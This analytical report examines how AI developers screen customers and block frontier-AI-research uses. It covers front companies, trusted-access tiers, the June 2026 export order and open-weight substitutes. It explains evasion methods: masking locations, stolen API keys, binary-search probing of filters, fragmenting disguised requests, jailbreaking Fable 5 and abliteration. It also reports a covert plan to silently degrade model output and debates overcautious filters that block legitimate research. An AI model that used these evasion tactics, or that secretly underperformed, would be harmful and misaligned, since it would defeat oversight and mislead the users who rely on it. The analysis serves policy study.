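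The Singapore company would pass an identity check, because it has a registration number and its director has a real passport. These checks are better at catching companies that don't exist. They also make it harder to open accounts in bulk, since OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation.

The ownership check is the one that should stop the laboratory. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reports that Chinese companies had been getting into Anthropic's services through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic therefore barred any organisation controlled from a region where it doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions.

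The laboratory can control the Singapore company indirectly even if its calculated stake is below the 50% limit. Suppose it owns 70% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of the Singapore company. Multiplying the two stakes gives the laboratory 42%. But the laboratory can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the Singapore company's other owners, so the laboratory is in control. Anthropic's wording covers this case because it bans control from those regions more broadly, and the 50% figure is only one instance.

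Proving who owns a customer is harder. Anthropic asks organisations to have their name, address and registration number ready for verification, but not a list of owners, so it would have to identify the owners some other way. If a friendly investor holds the shares on the laboratory's behalf, the official register may not show this either.

A developer can see the internet address that each request comes from, but customers can easily disguise their location. An engineer in Beijing, for example, can send requests through a rented server in Singapore. Research agents make the address even less informative, because an agent may run on a cloud server in one country for a person in another. According to OpenAI's Daybreak instructions, organisations approved to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, must send their requests from internet addresses on an agreed list. This ties the account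 to particular machines, though the people instructing those machines could still be anywhere.

OpenAI may also ask a business what it does and how it intends to use the models. The Singapore company can say that it makes logistics software, which may be true for the first few weeks. Even a false answer helps the developer, because monitors can compare it with the company's behaviour. A logistics firm whose agents spend all day tuning the training of a large language model would stand out, but little would look odd if the company had said it did machine-learning research.

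### Tiers of trusted access

Looking for flaws in your own software is much like looking for flaws in somebody else's, so the filters that stop attackers from misusing ordinary frontier models also hinder security researchers doing defensive work. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax the filters for customers they have vetted.

OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has had two such tiers since August 2026. This is what they offered in late November:

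| Tier | Who can get it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |

The top tier, Red, allows far more hacking requests than the others. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Red, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

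Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and their planned work. OpenAI also considers how much they could strengthen cybersecurity in general. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval, and customers aren't allowed to resell their access or build it into products for other people.

Anthropic began by choosing its own partners. For Project Glasswing, which started with a model called Mythos Preview, it selected organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if compromised. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for the newest Mythos model through verification programmes. From the start of December,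 eligible US public-sector security teams could also use it on a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants fixed.

AI research isn't among the stated purposes of these tiers. Daybreak is for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. A laboratory that wants OpenAI's research agents has little reason to apply for Daybreak, because Daybreak removes only refusals about hacking, and ordinary customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes, but that limit depends on the task.

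A tier for AI research would also be harder to design. Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, which separates defenders from attackers fairly well. The same rule wouldn't keep out the Beijing laboratory, because it owns the training code it wants to improve. A developer would have to ask how many chips the applicant has, whether it is training a general-purpose model and who will get the result. A front company can lie about all of these, though a large purchase of chips leaves records.

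### Monitoring, re-checking and removal

Once the Singapore company has an account, its behaviour may give it away, provided that the developer keeps records. Some business customers want zero data retention, meaning that the developer doesn't store their requests. Daybreak approval doesn't include this by default. For Fable 5, Anthropic went further and required that all customer data be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this has real downsides with customers, but says that it lets the company investigate attempts to get round its safeguards.

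If front companies are rare, even good monitoring will flag many honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 organisations use agents for machine-learning work and 20 of them are fronts. A monitoring system that catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 18 fronts and about 100 honest customers. The developer then has to investigate about 118 companies to find the 18 fronts. If it closes every flagged account without investigating, most of those accounts will belong to honest customers.

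A customer's ownership can change after the first check. OpenAI could hardly have missed SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, but a sale of shares in a small Singapore company won't make the news. A developer would need to ask about ownership periodically and require customers to report changes in between.

In August, OpenAI found that a technical fault had affected its verification of individual Daybreak Blue users. It withdrew their access and told them they could reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would get back in. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide at the time offered no appeals. A developer can evidently remove a whole group of users at once, in this case because of its own mistake.

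Customers removed from a trusted tier usually lose only the extra access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual Daybreak members had until 1 September to protect their accounts with a physical security key, or they would go back to standard model access. A customer who fails OpenAI's general verification can likewise keep its existing access. This makes sense when only the extra access is dangerous. But ordinary access may be enough for a laboratory that wants research agents, so the developer would have to close the laboratory's account to exclude it.

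### The order of 12 June 2026

The choices described so far are ones that companies make about their own customers. In June the US government made the choice for Anthropic, based on people's nationality.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

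At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

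The letter didn't give Anthropic details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the flaws described in the Amazon report. It also asked eight other models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, to reproduce the single exploit, and all of them did. By Anthropic's account, the order kept foreigners from using a capability they could get from its competitors, including a Chinese one.

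Anthropic had a stake in that result and ran the tests itself. The Center for AI Safety also pointed out that the company had considered the less restricted Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release. Fable 5 might be too dangerous as well if people could easily get round its safeguards. Both arguments may be right, because the Amazon technique could have been harmless while a better one, not yet found, would have exposed much more. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a technique that broadly unlocks a model's hacking abilities.

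The two sides had also been fighting for months. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describes lawsuits over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a security risk. This history makes the motive for the June order harder to judge from outside, though it doesn't prove that the motive was political.

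Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The release covered more than 100 companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

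By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The filter also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

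To resolve this, officials first approved a list of organisations, and then Anthropic changed what the model would do for everybody. Neither step involved sorting users by nationality. But the company updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect people's citizenship and nationality, so it may be better prepared for a second order.

Better records would be of limited help. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as identification, and a licence often doesn't show citizenship. A passport does, but the person who shows it may not be the one who uses the model. A company's programmers often share one API account, and the developer sees only the account. In practice the employer would have to work out which of its staff may use the model, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to consider what internal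 controls they need for this. If an American sets an AI agent to work and a Canadian colleague reads its report the next morning, it also isn't obvious whether the Canadian has had access to the model.

Nationality is also a poor guide to whose research an agent will help. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the damage it said its Canadian teams had suffered. The ban on foreign nationals alone wouldn't have covered an American engineer on the Beijing laboratory's payroll, or stopped Anthropic's American researchers from using the models to build better ones. The order was a clumsy attempt at exclusion, and any effect on the pace of research would have come from the loss of foreign colleagues.

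### When officials choose the customers

The Biden administration had earlier taken a different approach with its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, which would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for close allies. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule.

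The Diffusion Rule controlled copies of the model but not requests from abroad to a model in the United States. The June order targeted those requests. According to the analysis on Mondaq, it was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI came under pressure. The administration asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations, while officials looked into security concerns. This was a request, but the government had recently shown what it could order instead.

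In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was deciding which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", which isn't quite a denial, because a company can volunteer for a programme in which officials approve its customers.

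Customers no longer need special approval to use GPT-5.6 Sol. In late November, OpenAI's instructions listed it among the models that ordinary customers could use with standard safeguards. The same instructions describe OpenAI reviewing Daybreak applications and don't mention a government role. Access to Mythos 5.2 likewise depends on Anthropic's own verification programmes. It is still unclear whether officials see or approve the lists of accepted customers, since the companies could have an understanding with the government that they don't disclose on their help pages.

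An official list would make exclusion more effective, because the Beijing laboratory couldn't simply apply to OpenAI after Anthropic turned it down. RUSI, a British defence think tank, complained in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the AI companies set their access standards ad hoc, and called for shared ones. But officials can't identify a hidden owner any better than the company can unless they also share what their tax authorities and intelligence agencies know.

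### Resellers, front companies and stolen accounts

A customer that can't pass these checks can go through a reseller, which buys access in its own name and forwards other people's requests. To the developer, the reseller looks like one busy customer, as do many honest businesses. Cursor, for example, forwards requests from many programmers. OpenAI bans such forwarding under Daybreak, but it can't ban it for the ordinary API without losing the companies that build products on its models. Instead, it would have to require those companies to verify their own users, and then check that they did.

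The Singapore company is an example of a front, a tactic used in practice. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, The Decoder noted that the Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that get round controls on American technology. A front that also does some genuine business is especially hard to spot, because most of its records will be true.

Other evaders use false or stolen accounts. They can forge an ID, or pay somebody to verify an account and hand it over. A physical security key makes it much harder to break into an existing account, since the thief would need the key. But programs usually connect with a secret string of characters, which a thief can copy. The list of approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber prevents a stolen string from working from the thief's own computer.

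Developers can't easily measure how often these evasion methods succeed, because they can count only the evaders they catch. Anthropic gave no figure when it said that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI admits in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Serious AI research does at least require a lot of access. If the Beijing laboratory had 50 researchers who each used as much agent work as the median researcher at OpenAI, it would spend $120,000 a day. One account of that size would attract attention. The laboratory could spread the work over 100 accounts at $1,200 a day each, but would need 100 people to verify them.

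Whether a laboratory should split its work across many accounts depends on how well the developer can connect them. Suppose each account has a 2% chance of being discovered in any month. A single large account would have a 78% chance of lasting a year. With 100 accounts, the developer has an 87% chance of finding at least one in the first month. If the accounts have nothing in common, the laboratory loses about two a month and replaces them. If they share a bank card or a block of internet addresses, it could lose all of them after the first discovery.

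The hardest customer to identify is probably a single, well-funded front company with a believable reason to do machine-learning research. Verification might never reveal who owns it. The developer could still refuse to help any customer with that research.

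## Blocking AI research as a use: the Claude Fable 5 safeguards

A use restriction is a rule or filter that blocks certain tasks for every customer. To enforce it, a developer only has to recognise the task, whereas refusing particular customers requires knowing who is behind each account. The Beijing laboratory's front company in Singapore might pass every identity check and still get no help with speeding up a training run, and a university in Ohio that sent the same request would get none either.

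The simplest use restriction is a contract clause. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from using its services to develop competing products, including by training AI models. The clause doesn't block requests, so it works only if the customer chooses to obey, or if Anthropic discovers a breach and closes the account or sues. A large American company with a legal department has good reasons to obey, but the Beijing laboratory has few, because it lied to get the account and the most likely penalty is losing it.

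Contract terms therefore hold back the competitors that obey them and let violators gain ground. Even well-known companies sometimes break such terms, as Musk's admission about xAI shows. Anthropic used this argument to justify a technical restriction in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, explaining that enforcing its ban automatically avoids speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

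### The hidden version

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A request that set off one of these filters went to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. The 319-page system card described a further restriction, on work to develop frontier language models. Anthropic gave three examples of such work:

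- Building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares huge amounts of data and feeds it to a model.
- Building distributed training infrastructure, which divides a training run among many chips and keeps them in step.
- Designing accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations.

Users would not be told about this restriction. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic listed three possible methods. Anthropic could change the wording of a request before the model processed it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

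For example, an agent under this restriction might write a data pipeline that runs without errors but leaves the chips idle a third of the time. The customer would have no obvious way to tell that Fable 5 could have done better.

Anthropic found it difficult to weaken the model without breaking it. In early prototypes, Mythos 5 repeatedly failed in its reasoning and showed what Anthropic called apparent distress. The company tracked this distress during development and reported that the launched version showed no more of it than the unrestricted model.

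Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It justified the restriction with a concern from section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, that it could speed up other developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards. According to the report, other developers could distil Anthropic's models, or learn its methods from leaks and from studying what the models do. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract more investment and chips to the industry.

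That list didn't include customers using Claude as a researcher. In the June card, Anthropic extended the concern to them, citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. The same card includes Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its senior researchers and that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. These positions are compatible because a smaller speed-up would still help a competitor.

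### The protest and the visible version

Researchers protested on social media within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose the best tools for his work in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would affect people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

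Anthropic backed down almost immediately. It apologised, told journalists that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and published a revised system card on 11 June. Under the new version, the Claude apps send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The API blocks flagged requests and returns a machine-readable reason, but customers can opt in to automatic fallback to the Opus model.

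If an agent runs overnight and its harness has no instructions for handling a refusal, a flagged request may stop the work until somebody arrives in the morning. If the customer has turned on the fallback, Opus 4.8 handles the request instead and the response records the switch, so a researcher can check that part of the work more carefully.

Anthropic had agreed to make the restriction visible but did not lift it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the added visibility but wanted the company to stop refusing this kind of work altogether. Lambert had earlier asked for something closer to what Anthropic did. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that the company was entitled to its visible filters for hacking and biology, and asked why AI research didn't have one too. He later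 praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### What a visible filter costs honest users

Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which had allowed the company to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

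Probing is easy when every flag comes with a notice. Suppose the Beijing laboratory has a training script of 64 functions, one of which sets off the filter. An engineer can send half the script and tell from whether a notice appears which half contains that function. Continuing to halve the code this way finds the function in six requests. The engineer can then rewrite it until the notices stop. To prevent this, Anthropic has to flag code that merely resembles the forbidden kind, and some of that code will belong to honest customers.

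With the hidden version, the engineer would have received working code each time and had to judge whether it was worse than the best Fable 5 could do, which is hard without having seen its best on the same task. The laboratory could compare the results with another model's, but it would need many trials because answers vary between attempts.

Forbidden requests are rare, as front companies are, so even a small error rate affects many honest users. Suppose 300 of every 1,000,000 requests are attempts to develop a frontier model, and a filter catches 90% of them, or 270. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,700 requests, or about 1,000, then only 21% of the 1,270 flagged requests are real attempts. If it wrongly flags just 0.01% of harmless requests, it makes about 100 mistakes, and 73% of its flags are correct.

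The numbers in this example are invented, but 300 in a million matches the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected to affect. Anthropic's figure covers every affected request, including any flagged by mistake. If it was accurate, the hidden version wrongly flagged at most about 0.03% of harmless requests, and much less if most of its flags were right. The revised card drops the estimate and states only that the filters shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

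A filter that is wrong about one request in a thousand overall can still be a constant nuisance to the people who work closest to its target, because the mistakes won't fall evenly on all customers. A filter for training code is unlikely to flag a florist's request for help with an invoice. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests concern machine learning, including the 300 real targets, and that all 1,000 mistakes fall among the other 9,700. Then the filter wrongly flags about a tenth of legitimate machine-learning requests, and an agent that sends 50 requests to finish a legitimate machine-learning job would be flagged about five times.

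Counting flags by account would help Anthropic distinguish the laboratory from an honest machine-learning team. In the example, the filter flags 90% of the laboratory's requests and 10% of the honest team's, so after 20 requests each, the laboratory would have about 18 flags and the team about two. Anthropic could investigate the laboratory and leave the team alone. But the laboratory can hide its work among ordinary programming requests, and an honest team with unusual training code may set off the filter every time.

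Visible mistakes are also easier to fix, because users can complain about them. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Interconnects, said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved no fallback, but users still found the filters frustrating. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy". In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the AI-development filter in the example made 85% fewer false flags and still caught 270 real targets, 64% of its flags would be correct, up from 21%.

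### Three hard cases

Better tuning helps only if the forbidden work differs from the permitted work in a way a filter can detect. The two often differ only in purpose or scale.

An interpretability researcher studies what happens inside a model. To find out which internal patterns appear when a model gives false answers, she might record billions of numbers from inside a large open-weight model, store them across several machines and train a second, smaller model to sort them into patterns. Her project isn't frontier development, but her code for dividing data among many chips looks much like part of a pretraining pipeline. She can explain her purpose to the agent, but the Beijing laboratory can also claim that its pretraining pipeline is interpretability work.

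In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that training code isn't labeled with its scale. A company fine-tuning a small model to sort customer emails uses the same methods for loading data and coordinating chips as a frontier developer. A settings file that lists eight chips instead of 8,000 would be a useful clue, but a user could easily remove it. Even an accurate file doesn't rule out frontier research, because frontier developers test many ideas on small models before spending money on a large one.

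In the remaining case, the laboratory sends a bug in fragments. It is training a model on thousands of chips, and every few hours the run stalls because one group of chips waits for a message that never arrives. An engineer copies out the 40 lines that send the message, renames the variables and asks why a program might wait forever. This looks like the kind of networking question that people who run websites ask every day. A filter that caught it would also have to block a lot of normal programming.

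However, this evasion creates work for the laboratory's engineers. If its agent had the whole project, it could read the logs, form a theory, change the code and restart the run. When an engineer has to choose the fragments, disguise them and combine the answers, the agent does little more than answer questions. A filter that fails to stop individual questions can therefore still deprive a laboratory of much of the benefit of automation. The laboratory could recover some of that benefit by having an open-weight model split up and disguise the work.

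Of these three cases, the filter is most likely to stop the interpretability researcher, who has no reason to hide anything, and least likely to stop the engineer with the disguised bug. Anthropic can reduce this unfairness by checking the accounts that set off the filter and exempting honest users, but that again requires working out who its customers are.

### Trust, safety research and commercial motive

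The most persuasive complaint about the hidden version was that it made every answer suspect. Anthropic expected it to affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand, but no organisation could know whether it was affected. Suppose the hidden version had wrongly been applied to the arithmetic experiment, causing the agent to sort the training data carelessly. Both models might have scored 69%, and the researcher would have dropped a promising idea without learning why the experiment had failed. With the visible version, she would know that Opus 4.8 had written the script, and she could check it.

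The complaint applies especially to safety research. People who study whether models deceive their users need to know whether an odd result comes from the model or from a restriction its developer has added. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is itself misaligned, meaning it doesn't act as its user intends. In the same system card, Anthropic listed a related risk, that a misaligned Claude could undermine research at other large AI developers. Anthropic deliberately weakening a model is different from a model sabotaging people for its own ends, but customers would find the two hard to tell apart.

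The visible version of the safeguards resolves most of these concerns. Some safety researchers still lose access to the best public model, but they know when it happens and can use something else.

Critics also accused Anthropic of presenting a commercial interest as a safety measure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the hidden policy lent weight to the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly, Goldman reported. Anthropic has an interest in keeping competitors from using its best model, and its contract already forbade that use. The safety concern may still be valid, because a company can gain from a restriction that also reduces a danger.

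Anthropic said it was worried about developers with weak safeguards, but the filter applies to developers regardless of their safeguards, so it blocks even a careful developer's pretraining pipeline. Anthropic already vets cyberdefenders and life scientists for access to Mythos. A similar programme for AI developers that required strong safeguards would address its stated worry much better. But it would also require Anthropic to judge its own competitors, which would revive the suspicion about its motives.

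Anthropic's February Risk Report further complicates the safety case by saying it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study moderately capable models, improve safety practices and write regulations. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states and bring very capable AI while chips are still fairly scarce, which would limit how suddenly things could change. The argument about democracies supports blocking the Beijing laboratory but gives no reason to block the university in Ohio, and a filter that looks only at the task can't treat them differently.

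Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more unequal. His first point is logically correct, because a filter on requests excludes customers without slowing the company that operates it. Anthropic could reply that it at least knows what safeguards its own models have, but that is a reason to trust Anthropic over its competitors, who may not agree.

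### How much a fallback withholds

A customer whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets help from a very capable model. These are the scores that Anthropic published for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the less restricted Mythos 5:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs, often across several files) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
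| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| FrontierCode Diamond (difficult changes to open-source software) | Not reported | 29.3% | 13.4% |

Falling back to Opus 4.8 lowers performance much more on difficult work. Opus 4.8 scores only about six points below Fable 5 on ordinary bugs, but less than half of Fable 5's score on the hardest coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench, about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts set off a safety filter and continued on Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's overall score was 3.7 points below that of Mythos 5.

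None of these tests measures the work that the AI-development filter targets, but FrontierSWE comes closer. It gives agents 20 hours for each of 17 large engineering problems, some of which involve machine-learning research, such as designing a new training method. Fable 5 came first, Opus 4.8 second and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 third. This suggests that a customer who lost Fable 5 for such work would have done better with the fallback, Opus 4.8, than with GPT-5.5.

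By a rough calculation, this might slow a laboratory down only slightly. Suppose that Fable 5 makes its research twice as fast, Opus 4.8 would make it 1.8 times as fast, and the targeted tasks make up a third of the work. If the filter catches 90% of those tasks, 30% of the work falls back to Opus 4.8. The research is then 1.94 times as fast as it would be without agents, about 3% slower than with unrestricted use of Fable 5. The loss would be 17% if Opus 4.8 made the research only 1.2 times as fast, and 23% if the laboratory had to do the blocked tasks without any agent.

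Anthropic couldn't impose that last, larger loss just by turning off the fallback, because a customer could send the blocked request directly to Opus 4.8, which was sold separately. As with a closed account, the customer would lose only the difference between Fable 5 and the best model they could still use.

That difference can disappear without any change to the filter. According to the revised card, blocked requests fall back to the most recent Opus model, and Opus models improve. *Claude Opus 5* (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 in some respects. Anthropic responded by giving Opus 5 cybersecurity safeguards similar to Fable 5's, but it still allowed users to look for flaws in source code. In September it released Opus 5.5, which its *Transparency Hub* describes as its new leading model (Anthropic, 2026). If blocked Fable 5 requests now went to Opus 5.5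 and no filter stopped them there, the restriction would withhold almost nothing.

It is unclear how widely the AI-development filter applies to Anthropic's later models. Its October summaries of two smaller ones, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, describe filters against biological and chemical misuse but mention none for AI development. These short summaries could easily have left one out, or Anthropic might reasonably apply such a filter only to its most capable models.

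Under a use restriction, a laboratory can also keep using Fable 5 for the permitted tasks and send only its pretraining code to an open-weight model, or to another developer's model if that developer allows such work.

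## Open-weight models as substitutes

If Anthropic's filter keeps flagging the Beijing laboratory's pretraining code, the laboratory can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and connect it to its existing harness. The model then runs on the laboratory's own chips, so no supplier can see or refuse its requests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the previous version in the same way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending any requests to Z.ai.

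### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every control that depends on its own servers, including the power to withdraw the model. If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, every downloaded copy would still work, and people could keep sharing them.

The safeguards that remain are the ones the developer trained into the model. Users can remove these by retraining the model to comply or by "abliteration", which means finding the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. Often users don't need either method. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused, and the testers just asked again. A laboratory that wants help with training code is unlikely to meet even occasional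 refusals, because developers want their models to write such code well.

Some developers release open weights under a licence that restricts their use. Epoch AI, for example, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open with "restricted use". Such a licence may deter a company with a legal department, as Anthropic's contract clause does, but Moonshot has no account to close if someone who has downloaded the weights ignores it.

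AI researchers have special reasons to want the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or studying their internals, partly because developers disclose too little about them. An open model also stays the same throughout a study, whereas a supplier can change or retire a hosted one before the study ends. A laboratory can also retrain an open model on its private code without showing that code to a competitor. But a laboratory that only wants an agent to work on its training code cares mainly about how good the agent is.

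### How far behind the open models are

Most estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones range from three to eight months. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking tasks. CAISI judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

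Estimates of the lag differ partly because they start counting from different dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. Counting from the release of GPT-5, which scores 150.0, gives a lag of eight and a half months. CAISI made the same kind of comparison when it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5. Epoch instead counts from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open one. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, on 18 November 2025, and that put the frontier above Kimi's level, so Epoch's method gives a lag of about five months. Epoch also treats a small shortfall as a tie. If it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, its average lag would rise from four months to six.

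Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depend on the choice of tests. Evaluators have matched GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, with closed models of quite different ages. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), for example, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from current benchmarks.

| Evaluator | Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
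|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, software, science and mathematics combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In AISI's tests, the lag was longer on long simulated tasks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

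Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because developers can practise for them. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a command-line tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Practice may not explain the whole difference, since PortBench could also be harder, which could widen the gap between the models. But DeepSeek's results point the same way, since V4 Pro looked about two months behind, instead of eight, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report.

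Research agents work for hours on unfamiliar code, so PortBench and the long simulated attacks resemble their job more than a mathematics quiz does. Six to eight months is therefore a more realistic lag for them than Epoch's average of four. Later results in other fields are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, and that open models were about seven months behind in September at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

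The lag has grown by one measure and shrunk by another. Epoch's average grew by a month between its two studies, while AISI's figure for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. A single release can also change the lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, on a simulated 32-step attack. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

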